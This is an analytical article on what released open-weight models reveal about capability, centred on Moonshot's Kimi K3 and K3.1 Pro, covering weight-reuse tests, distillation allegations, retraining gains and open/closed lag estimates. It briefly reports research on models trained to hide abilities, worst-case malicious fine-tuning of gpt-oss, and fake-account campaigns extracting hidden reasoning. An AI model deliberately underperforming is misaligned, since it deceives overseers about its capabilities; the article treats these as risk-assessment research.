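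A chip that carries out a quadrillion operations a second and rents for $5 an hour would do the arithmetic for a million tokens in 208 seconds, at a cost of about 29 cents. Moonshot AI charges $15 for a million output tokens. The real cost is well above 29 cents, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. How much a company can reduce that waiting depends on its software and its number of customers. The files therefore give a rough lower limit on running cost but do not show whether Moonshot makes a profit.

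Memory is the more immediate obstacle for most outsiders. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more chips that communicate at high speed. NVIDIA's version on Hugging Face runs on eight of its B300 chips, but this set-up limits each conversation to about 197,000 tokens, less than a fifth of K3's maximum.

### How one idea about attention spread

Long conversations need extra memory because of attention, the part of a model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. In the usual design, every attention layer has many "heads", and each head stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token. K3 has 96 heads per layer. If each head in all 93 layers stored a key and a value of 128 numbers each, a conversation of a million tokens would take up about 4.8 terabytes at two bytes per number, three times the size of the model.

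DeepSeek introduced a way to shrink this store in DeepSeek-V2, in 2024. Instead of saving every key and value, its "multi-head latent attention" compresses what the layer needs to remember about a token into one short list and works out the keys and values from it when they are needed. In symbols, if *x* is the model's internal description of a token, the layer stores only

*c* = *Wx*

where *W* is a grid of trained numbers and *c* is much shorter than the keys and values together.

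Moonshot used DeepSeek's published design as the starting point for a larger model, Kimi K2. A copy of K2 on Hugging Face, *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, includes a file called configuration_deepseek.py, and the chip company AMD's version on the same site labels its architecture "deepseek_v3". K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters and DeepSeek's models of that period had 671 billion, so Moonshot did not simply republish DeepSeek's weights.

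The corresponding file for Moonshot AI's K3, configuration_kimi_k3.py, describes a design that has moved further from DeepSeek's. Only 24 of the 93 layers use compressed attention, in a modified form. The other 69 use Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention, which updates a fixed-size summary with each token, so its memory use does not grow with the text. The software library vLLM stores 576 numbers per token for each compressed layer. At two bytes per number, a million tokens take about 29 gigabytes across the 24 layers, compared with 4.8 terabytes for the usual design.

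Other groups are now building on Moonshot's work. *Complex KDA* (2026), a paper by researchers with European funding and computing time, analyses Kimi Delta Attention and tries to improve it. The models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which are separate from Kimi K2 despite the name, follow DeepSeek's approach of using many small experts. Three of the smaller models also take their number of layers, width and arrangement of attention heads from Alibaba's Qwen3.

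Rivals learn methods from a release as well as getting a model to use, so design is a poor guide to who is ahead. When two models share a feature, the developer that published it first has shown some ability to invent, while the second has shown that it can make a published idea work, often at a larger scale.

### Testing whether two models share an ancestor

Besides borrowing a design, a developer can start training from another company's published weights, which saves most of the expense of building a base model. Anyone who has both sets of weights can usually detect the reuse of weights.

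The test relies on the order of units within a layer being arbitrary. Swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the model computes. Training begins from random numbers, so two developers who start separately end up with their units in unrelated orders. Unit 5 in one model is no more likely to resemble unit 5 in the other than to resemble unit 900. Fine-tuning, by contrast, adjusts the weights but keeps the units in their original order.

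To test two models of the same shape, a researcher measures the average similarity between units with the same number, then shuffles the units of one model and measures again, many times over. If *k* of *N* shuffles give a similarity at least as high as the original order, then

*p* = (1 + *k*)/(1 + *N*)

is the *p*-value, the probability of a result this extreme if the models are unrelated. With 999 shuffles and no ties, unrelated models have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing the highest similarity in their original order.

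Another version pairs each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and counts how many pairs occupy the same position in their layers. For unrelated models, the expected count is one, regardless of layer size. Each of K3's experts has 3,072 units, so if 3,000 of them matched units in the same position, coincidence would not be a plausible explanation.

A developer could try to hide borrowing by shuffling the units before release. But each of K3's experts has two sets of incoming connections to the same units, so a researcher can match those units to the suspected source's using one set, then using the other, and compare the results. The two matchings should largely agree if the model is a disguised copy, and only about as often as chance would predict if the models are unrelated.

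Long further training weakens these signals, and changes to the model's shape make the comparison harder. Many licences allow developers to reuse weights, so borrowed weights are not necessarily a sign of wrongdoing. A layer-by-layer comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with K3 should show which layers Moonshot kept.

These tests can't settle the accusations that American companies have made against Moonshot. Outsiders don't have the weights of Claude or GPT to compare with K3's. Even with those weights, the tests could miss copying, because a developer can train a model on another model's answers starting from its own random weights, and then the two models' units have no reason to correspond.

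### What a tokenizer reveals

A release also includes the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. K3's tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary can represent text in fewer tokens but takes up more memory. For this reason, *K2-Horizon* uses a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens for its smallest model, which is meant for mobile phones, and about 251,000 for the others.

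Many tokenizers also preserve some information about the text that developers used to make them. In the common method, a program starts with single characters or bytes, merges the pair that most often occurs side by side in that text into a new token, and repeats. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in order, and the order depends on the languages in the text.

For instance, suppose the sample contained only English and German. In English, the pair "th" occurs 30 times per thousand characters and "ch" 10 times. In German, "th" occurs 5 times and "ch" 25 times. (These numbers are invented.) If the program merged "th" first, the share of English, *a*, must satisfy

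30*a* + 5(1 − *a*) ≥ 10*a* + 25(1 − *a*)

which means that at least half of the sample was English. A real tokenizer contains tens of thousands of merges, and each one narrows the range of possible mixtures. The same method can estimate how much computer code the sample contained.

A tokenizer may be trained on different data from the model. Developers also reuse tokenizers, in which case the merges reflect another company's data. A match between two models' tokenizers is a reason to check their weights for evidence of a common ancestor, but doesn't establish that they have one.

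### The distillation allegations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using many fake accounts to collect Claude's answers for training. Wildeford and Bearman report over 16 million exchanges across about 24,000 accounts in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot for more than 3.4 million.

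Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* sets out its reasons for blaming these companies. Data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In MiniMax's case, the timing also fitted the company's published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, the operators turned to it within 24 hours. Just Security, a legal and policy site, describes a somewhat different aim for DeepSeek, which allegedly used Claude to grade answers so that its own model could learn from the grades. OpenAI made similar claims about DeepSeek to a US House committee.

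The dispute over K3 began within days of its launch on 16 July. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that American officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. The next day, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports both statements. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal distillation platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection.

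Moonshot AI had already denied the rumours. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, told reporters on 21 July that K3's improvement came mainly from original changes to its architecture, and that the model was not a distilled copy of an existing one. China's commerce ministry later said the American accusations against companies such as Moonshot AI had no factual or legal basis, and promised to respond to any sanctions.

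Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers also objected to the lack of evidence. According to Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, some doubted that Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities because the two launches were so close together. The timing makes it very unlikely that Fable influenced K3's architecture or most of its training. It is weaker evidence against Fable's use in the last stage of post-training, which might take only a few weeks.

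In September, Anthropic reported that over ten days Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fake accounts. If that is right, it is another reason to test downloaded weights instead of a hosted service. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of recovering Claude's hidden reasoning, the working that a model does before its answer. The Stack's *Stolen valor* describes independent research suggesting that Moonshot may have found a way to do this. The research also implicated GLM-5.2.

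On 30 September OpenAI made a similar accusation. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which is valuable for training because it shows each step towards an answer. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users, with people associated with Moonshot at the core of the effort. OpenAI did not say how many of the attempts succeeded, and was unsure whether all the operators belonged to one group.

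OpenAI's account is better evidence about Moonshot's conduct than about K3. The activity started at a low level on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after Moonshot put K3 on sale. Most of it therefore came too late to shape K3 as launched. It could have contributed to K3.1 Pro, which came out in November, but OpenAI has not shown that it did.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 does well on general tests but falls far behind in hacking, and treats this gap as possible evidence that K3 learned from Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those answers would have seen few examples. This is a reasonable guess, but other explanations also fit. K3 also trails on research-level physics, which Anthropic has no comparable reason to block. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier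 in hacking than overall, the opposite of what The Decoder's explanation would predict if Z.ai had also relied on Claude.

The accusations and Moonshot's denial are partly compatible. Huang reportedly denied that distillation explains K3's improvement, which is a narrower claim than saying Moonshot never trained on Claude's answers. The files support him on architecture, since they contain a design that no earlier open-weight model used at this scale, but they offer no such support on post-training. Anthropic's and OpenAI's evidence about requests is specific enough to take seriously, but it comes from their own records, which outsiders cannot inspect, and both companies compete with Moonshot.

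### Could a company that borrows also lead?

Even if a developer distilled a rival's model, its own model is as capable as the tests show. Distillation matters more when forecasting what the developer could do without a model to copy.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) explains why training on a leading model's solutions might make a developer look stronger than it is. In reinforcement learning, a better model solves more of its practice problems, so it has more advanced successes to learn from, and developers can use these to train the next base model. A leading company has to repeat this cycle many times. A follower that trains on the leader's solutions benefits from many rounds without working out how to run them. It may come close to the leader's scores and still be unable to make the next advance first.

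CNAS acknowledges that a stronger base model makes post-training more productive, and a developer can't get a strong base model from a few million conversations. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot contained 5,000 tokens, they would total 17 billion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on the earlier model, puts the first stage of that model's training at 15.5 trillion tokens, about 900 times as many. Seventeen billion tokens could make a large difference in post-training, where developers use far less data, but Moonshot still had to train the base model itself.

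According to Chinese press coverage of Moonshot AI's reply, Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and is a critic of K3's release, conceded that distillation could not account for the model's performance. A developer that distills a rival's model can also add its own reinforcement learning and surpass that model on some tasks. Distillation has ordinary uses that don't involve a rival's model. For example, Moonshot trained specialist versions of K3 for different kinds of work and then distilled them into the single model it released.

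On balance, K3 is good evidence that Moonshot can design and train a very large base model, and weaker evidence that it could have reached the same level in post-training on its own. If American companies have really blocked access to their models' reasoning and Moonshot's future releases keep pace anyway, dependence on American models becomes a less likely explanation for its results. K3.1 Pro came too soon to be a clear test, because Moonshot could have trained it on material from before the summer.

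### What the files leave out

The files do not include the full training data. The tokenizer gives hints about the mixture of languages, and testers can sometimes get a model to repeat memorised passages, but neither provides a complete list of sources. Most of what outsiders know about the data, including the reported size of 15.5 trillion tokens for K2, comes from the developer's own statements.

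The files also leave out failed experiments. K3 has a component with 401 million parameters for processing images. According to Moonshot's report, the company first tried starting this component from an existing image model, which made training unstable, and then trained it from scratch. The files contain only the version trained from scratch. A rival that copied K3's design would save the time Moonshot spent on ideas it abandoned, but would not learn from the files what those ideas were or what Moonshot might try next.

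The files also cannot confirm how efficiently Moonshot AI trained the model. The company claims that K3's design and training methods together make about 2.5 times better use of computing power than K2's. Checking this would require training models of several sizes with both approaches and comparing the results. Huang also credited a new training algorithm with getting as much from 20 trillion tokens as other methods get from 40 trillion, but the finished weights don't show how many tokens were used in training.

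Nobody can judge a model's capability from its dimensions alone. DeepSeek V4 Pro has more than twice as many total parameters as GLM-5.2 and more active parameters, but GLM-5.2 did better on AISI's hacking tasks.

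## What retraining a released model shows

Tools, extra attempts and further training can all raise a model's score, so a complete set of weights does not determine that score. The developer can use the same methods in private.

Moonshot's own results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which IT之家 reproduces, show how much tools can matter. The scores below are the percentage of Humanity's Last Exam questions answered correctly.

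| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.8 | 67.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.6 | 65.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 57.2 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 51.1 | 70.0 | 18.9 |

K3.1 Pro scores lowest of the four without tools and highest with them. If the tools include web search, some of the gain may come from finding published answers, since the exam has been public for a long time. Published answers are less likely to explain its results on ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles. K3.1 Pro solves 29.8% of the puzzles on an average attempt. It solves 39.0% at least once in five attempts, and 63.0% when it can also run Python code.

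### How much can happen after the first training run?

Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to put gains like these on a common scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They asked how much more training computing a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. If *P*(*C*) is the score of a plain model trained with computing *C*, and *P*ₑ(*C*) is its score with some improvement *e*, the "compute-equivalent gain" is the number *G* for which

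*P*(*GC*) = *P*ₑ(*C*)

If a calculator raises a model's score from 40 to 50, and models without one need eight times the training to reach 50, then the calculator is equivalent to an eightfold increase in training. Most of the methods in the survey were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

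Those estimates are now mainly of historical interest. They were based on other people's published results, and a method that gave a twentyfold gain on one benchmark might do nothing on another. They also predate large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that such training had raised the score of a base model it had already published from 15.6% to 71.0% on a mathematics competition. DeepSeek later said the reasoning training for R1 cost $294,000, around 5% of the roughly $5.6 million spent on the base model. That share was already well above the 2023 figure, and some developers have since spent a much larger one.

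### From Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's two 2026 models are the closest thing to a natural experiment on how much retraining can improve a released model. They are the same size, and Moonshot launched them about 100 days apart. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot added reinforcement learning and also reworked its training software so that more computing would keep producing gains.

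The scores in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Kimi K3*, kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* and IT之家.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.3 | 44 | 55 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 13% | 65.7% |
| GDPval-AA (office tasks, rating) | 1534 | 1846 |
| Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks | 55.95% | 61.2% |
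| Moonshot's stress test for invented answers (lower is better) | 23.4% | 8.3% |
| Agent Arena, overall (relative to the average model) | +0.9% | +5.1% |
| Agent Arena, reliability of shell commands | −4.5% | +7.9% |

K3.1 Pro's 11-point rise on the index closed most of the gap to Claude Opus 5.5, the leading model, which scored 58 on the same version. K3.1 Pro's score of 46 is from version 5 of the index and is not comparable with K3's 44. GDPval-AA uses the chess rating system, in which a 312-point lead means winning about 86% of direct comparisons.

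The gains are very uneven. Terminal-Bench 4.0 made up 10% of the old index and, if the index simply averages percentages, accounts for about 5 of the 11 points. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro gained only about 5 percentage points.

K3 probably had a specific weakness in command-line work. Its 13% on Terminal-Bench was unusually low for a strong open-weight model, since GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both score about 42% in Moonshot's table. Agent Arena's results, which draw on more than 17,500 sessions in which users gave K3.1 Pro long tasks, also suggest this weakness. Agent Arena measures how often shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) go wrong. K3 was worse than the average model on that measure, and K3.1 Pro is clearly better. A model that can write good code but keeps making mistakes at the command line will fail most of Terminal-Bench, so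 correcting those mistakes could reveal a lot of ability that the base model already had.

Extra post-training brought K3.1 Pro level with the best closed models at ordinary command-line work but left it far behind on scientific work. On the research tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science, Moonshot itself reports 38.1% for K3.1 Pro and 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra, which confirms the wide gap that Artificial Analysis found.

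### What else changed?

Raschka cautions that a difference in index scores does not show what caused it, because training data, post-training, tools, reasoning settings and the amount of computing used per answer all affect the scores. K3 and K3.1 Pro differ in at least three ways besides the amount of reinforcement learning.

Moonshot replaced some of the full-attention layers with "gated sparse" layers, which look back at only part of the earlier text. According to IT之家, the purpose was to reduce the computation needed to process long texts. The model's Hugging Face page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has a new architecture label, "kimi_k31". K3 has 24 full-attention layers out of 93, so the change affects at most about a quarter of the layers. It seems unlikely to explain much of the improvement in scores, though the reduced computation would have let Moonshot train the model more on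 long tasks.

K3.1 Pro also does more work per task. Moonshot cut all its prices by a third, but the average cost of a task in the Artificial Analysis index only fell from $2.00 to $1.98. At K3's prices, the same work would have cost $2.97, nearly 50% more than it did with K3. The model writes only 14% more text than K3, too little to explain the difference. Either it reads much more, as an agent that takes more steps would, or less of what it reads qualifies for the discount on text the service has already processed. If it takes more steps, part of the 11-point gain comes from using more computation. Training a model to use extra steps well is also an achievement, but K3 might have made some of the same gain with a better agent program.

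The training data is the least certain of the three. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from "mid-training" as well as from reinforcement learning. Mid-training comes between the first large pass over text and post-training, and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. If Moonshot ran a new mid-training stage for K3.1 Pro, the model learned from new text as well as from practice, so "more post-training" is only part of the explanation.

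An earlier series of Moonshot models shows why equal size is weak evidence of equal training. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists Kimi K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6 with 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters each. But according to Moonshot's model card for K2.5, the company continued the first stage of training on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, roughly as many as it had originally used for K2. Someone who saw only the matching sizes might have attributed the whole improvement to post-training.

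Extra reinforcement learning is still the best explanation for most of K3.1 Pro's gain. It is the change Moonshot emphasises, and the largest improvements are in agent work, where practice should help most. K3's score of 44 in July was accurate for that model, but it was at least 11 points below what Moonshot could get from the same base model, as K3.1 Pro showed within about three months.

### What outsiders can add

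A developer that publishes weights lets others try to make the same kind of improvement. According to Metro Libre, K3.1 Pro's licence permits modification and fine-tuning. It has the same kind of condition for large resellers as K3's, and it requires very large products to display the model's name. Tools for reinforcement learning on K3 were ready the day its weights came out. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how its developers prepared them with Moonshot and NVIDIA.

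The best-known example of an outside firm doing this is Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool. In March 2026 it launched a coding model called Composer 2 without saying where the base model came from. TechCrunch reported that Cursor acknowledged starting from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 after a user found Kimi's name in the model's internal identifier. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing for the final model went into the base and the rest went into Cursor's own training. Outsiders can't check that figure, but if it is right, Cursor's post-training cost about three times as much as the original training, compared with under 1% in the 2023 survey.

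Cursor reported 61.7% for Composer 2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Moonshot had reported 50.8% for K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing bugs in several programming languages, the figures were almost the same, 73.7% and 73.0%. The companies used different test set-ups, so small differences mean little. Still, the pattern resembles K3.1 Pro's, with a large gain at the command line and a much smaller one elsewhere.

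Composer 2 makes releases harder to use as evidence of capability, for both Moonshot and Cursor. It showed that K2.5's weights could support a better coding agent than the one Moonshot had published. It also showed that Cursor could do strong post-training, but not that Cursor could build a base model of that quality. Until the identifier came to light, an observer might well have credited Cursor with both the base model and the post-training.

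Retraining the largest models takes far more equipment than testing them does. Applied Compute, a company that has run reinforcement learning on K3, reports that its software originally needed 12 bytes of ordinary server memory per parameter, or about 34 terabytes for the whole model, before its engineers cut this by nearly a third. The company says that generating the model's practice answers takes at least two servers with NVIDIA's B300 chips to run well in the four-bit format, or four in the sixteen-bit format, and that the training itself needs more. Most independent testers, including AISI with its light-touch set-up, do not attempt this kind of retraining, so their scores for K3 are weak evidence of how good the model could become.

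### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then measured the result to estimate what the most capable misuser could do with the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the study in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with its own closed models, above all o3, released that April, and with the strongest open-weight models of the time, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 in both fields, and o3 was below the level that OpenAI calls "High", at which its safety policy requires stronger precautions. The retrained model scored slightly higher than the open models on some biology tests, but on most biology tests at least one open model came close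 to it without special retraining. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing gpt-oss.

The comparison with o3 is the most useful part for judging capability from releases. OpenAI had the weights, its own training methods and plenty of computing power, yet it could not bring gpt-oss up to the level of o3, which it was already selling. A foreign laboratory that did everything possible with the downloaded files would have scored gpt-oss higher and more accurately, but would still have underestimated OpenAI. In the earlier equation, raising the measured score *M* to *R*, the most the weights can do, does not correct for the developer's decision to publish a weaker model.

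The study has two weaknesses as an estimate of *R*. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had some interest in finding a low ceiling, although it asked outside experts to review its methods. More importantly, the ceiling depends on how much training the attacker does and on the methods available that year. K3.1 Pro gained 11 points on a general index through a much larger round of training than a safety test normally includes. It would be safer to treat *R* as a figure for a given budget and date than as a permanent property of the files.

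Fine-tuning can also uncover abilities that a model has but does not show. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability and found that a modest amount of fine-tuning usually brought it back.

### Abilities that were never in the weights

In all these cases, the model already had most of what it needed. Fine-tuning is much less effective when the developer kept the relevant material out of the original training data.

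O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The filtered models knew less about the subject but did about as well as the others on everything else the researchers measured. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this, and by the researchers' measure they withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with earlier safeguards added after training.

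This resistance has limits. The models had trained on about 550 billion tokens, so even the longest attack used less than a thousandth as much text. An attacker with a large budget could train on far more. Filtered models could also use the missing information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. And K3.1 Pro is about 400 times the size of the models in the experiment. A model that large might work out from general science some of what the filter removed.

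An outside analyst who tries and fails to restore an ability in a released model learns nothing about whether the developer has that ability. Besides the filtered models, the researchers had models trained in the same way on unfiltered data. A company could also train both kinds, publish only the filtered model and keep the other.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot appears to have done something similar on a much larger scale. As it increased the post-training of K3.1 Pro, the model got better at finding security flaws. The company attributed this to hacking material that had got into the training text and the practice tasks. For the published version, it removed this material from both but kept general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier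 of cyber capability".

The evidence for the effect is an internal test that uses recently discovered flaws in the Linux kernel and other widely used software. The published model scored 81.0% on it, and the version without the removal scored 90.5%. According to kv.by, K3 solved 33.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 85.7%. IT之家's table also lists GLM-5.3, at 57.1%.

All five percentages are consistent with a 21-problem test. If the test has 21 problems and each model tried each problem once, the scores are as follows.

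| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 19 |

The fall from 90.5% to 81.0% would then be a difference of two problems, with one version of K3.1 Pro failing two and the other failing four. If six failures fell at random between two equally good models, the split would be at least this uneven about two times in three. So the test is far too small to show whether Moonshot removed any hacking ability, let alone how much.

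The improvement over K3 is much clearer. K3.1 Pro solved ten more problems than K3 even without the hacking data. It scored 74.7% on ExploitBench in Moonshot's own testing, compared with the 32% that AISI and CAISI had measured for K3. The set-ups may differ, but K3 did not refuse the institutes' hacking tasks, according to The Decoder, so refusals do not explain its lower score. Finding flaws in software depends heavily on general programming, which Moonshot kept in the training. Biology may be easier to filter, because more of the danger lies in particular facts.

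Moonshot's filter is also probably easier to reverse than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data from the start of training. Moonshot describes removing material from the later stages, and it trained K3.1 Pro's base model before it announced any such policy, so whatever the base model learned about security is probably still in the weights.

Even so, Moonshot's statement establishes that the company trained a version of K3.1 Pro on hacking data and knows how to do it again. However much the two versions differ, Moonshot has more know-how in this field than it has published. A released model can therefore be weaker in one subject than a model its developer could build, with no refusal for a tester to get around and nothing in the files to show what is missing.

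An unexplained weakness in one subject does not prove that a developer filtered its training data. K3 was much further behind in hacking than in most other subjects, but nobody has shown that Moonshot filtered its data. Moonshot plans to allow more cybersecurity ability in its open models over time because defenders can use it too. If a later Kimi model is suddenly much better at hacking, some of the improvement may come from a change in what Moonshot is willing to publish.

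## How many months open models trail closed ones

Scores from different tests are hard to compare, so analysts often convert the distance between open and closed models into time. The usual calculation is a subtraction. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights on date *D*, and the model scores *S* on some test. If *T* is the earliest date on which the public could use a closed model scoring at least *S*, then

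lag = *D* − *T*

GLM-5.2, an open model, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026. The first closed model to score as high was GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, and the web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* counts that interval as GLM-5.2's lag. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60. The lag does not measure the nine-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5, or predict how long open models will take to close it.

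Some analysts instead start from a landmark closed model and measure how long an open one took to match it, which can give a very different figure for the same release. In *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, the first open model to reach GPT-4's level was Llama 3.1 405B, released 16 months after GPT-4. Raschka puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind, because he looks back from its release to the first closed model with its score. Llama's release came 71 days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024. The two figures come from different tests and also measure different things. The 16 months is how long only closed models had GPT-4's level of ability, while the 71 days is the age of the closed model that Llama had just matched.

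### Estimates from 2026

Recent estimates range from two to seven months, and they use different measures. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, and its *Open-weight models* lists a separate result for hacking. Mozilla fitted trends to the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, which applies item response theory to put models released years apart on one scale.

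| Estimate | Date | How it counts | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | Average over every day in the period | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | Published 16 October 2026 | GLM-5.3 against earlier closed leaders | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla's fit, in Tom's Hardware | Data to 1 September 2026 | Distance between two trends in task length | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, at release | 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, up to the day its weights came out | 64 days |
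| Raschka, a month later | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, up to 3 December | 93 days |

Epoch's general figure is the oldest of these. Its data stop before the release of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

### A lag that grows every day

Raschka's two figures describe the same model on the same index. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed, because no better open model had come out. An analyst who counted to the launch of Moonshot's hosted service, 12 days before the weights came out, would get 52 days.

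The lag grows steadily between strong open releases and drops when one comes out. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and K3.1 Pro's weights followed 100 days later. If no other open release had narrowed the gap in between, the lag would have reached 194 days on 3 November and fallen to 64 the next day. Measuring only on the two release days would give lags of about three months and two months, while averaging over every day between them would give nearly five months.

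Epoch AI measures the lag on each day in its period and averages the results. For each day, it takes the best open model then available and finds the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Averaging prevents an analyst from picking a flattering day, but a five-month period contains only a few important open releases, so one more or fewer could change the average.

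The word "significantly" matters because closed models advance in steps, and a tiny difference in score can change an open model's measured lag by months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scores 149.94 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.00. On a strict comparison, GLM-5.1 was still behind a model released 243 days earlier. Another tenth of a point would have put it ahead of GPT-5 and could have cut its lag by as much as 103 days, since the next closed model ahead of it might have been Gemini 3 Pro, from November. But each score has a margin of error of several points, so a difference of a tenth of a point isn't meaningful.

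To allow for this, Epoch draws random samples from its benchmark results, with repeats, and recalculates the models' scores for each sample. It treats an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This is generous to open models, since one that scores lower in 94% of them still counts as having caught up. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

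Epoch's score differences also suggest that four months is somewhat low. The average difference was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart. Other companies reached some of the scores in between sooner than OpenAI did, so eight months would be too high an estimate of the lag, but six months fits the scores better than four.

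### Measuring between trend lines

Mozilla calculated its figure of 4.4 months differently. It used estimates from the research organisation METR of the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted one trend to the closed models and another to the open ones, then measured the gap between them in months. A fitted trend smooths out the steps, so a single release or a tenth of a point affects the result much less.

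But when two trends have different slopes, the distance between them depends on where one measures it. By Mozilla's estimate, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. Suppose the figure of 4.4 months means that open models are now where closed models were 4.4 months ago. Open models can then complete tasks

2^(−4.4/5.5) ≈ 57%

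as long as closed models can. If it means that open models will need 4.4 months to reach the level closed models have today, which is closer to how Tom's Hardware describes it, the figure is

2^(−4.4/3.9) ≈ 46%.

The underlying measurements are also weak at this level of ability. According to Mozilla, closed models can do tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours. METR's January update (2026) included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the other 26. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are chosen.

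### Which abilities, and whose questions?

The lag varies by subject even when the same organisation measures it. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, close to its figure for hacking and well above its four months for general ability. The lag can be much shorter in command-line work. Tom's Hardware reported that GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 on one public test, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 only two months earlier.

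Epoch's hacking and general figures may differ partly because of the choice of end date. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August, and Epoch published its result in mid-October. If the six to seven months are counted back from the launch, GLM-5.3 matched the closed leaders of January or February, or those of March or April if counted from publication.

The gap shown by a general index also depends on how many of the index's questions are public. Epoch AI acknowledges that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more for public ones. It says its four-month estimate may therefore be too low. The October 2026 revision of the Artificial Analysis index does not settle whether that explanation is right.

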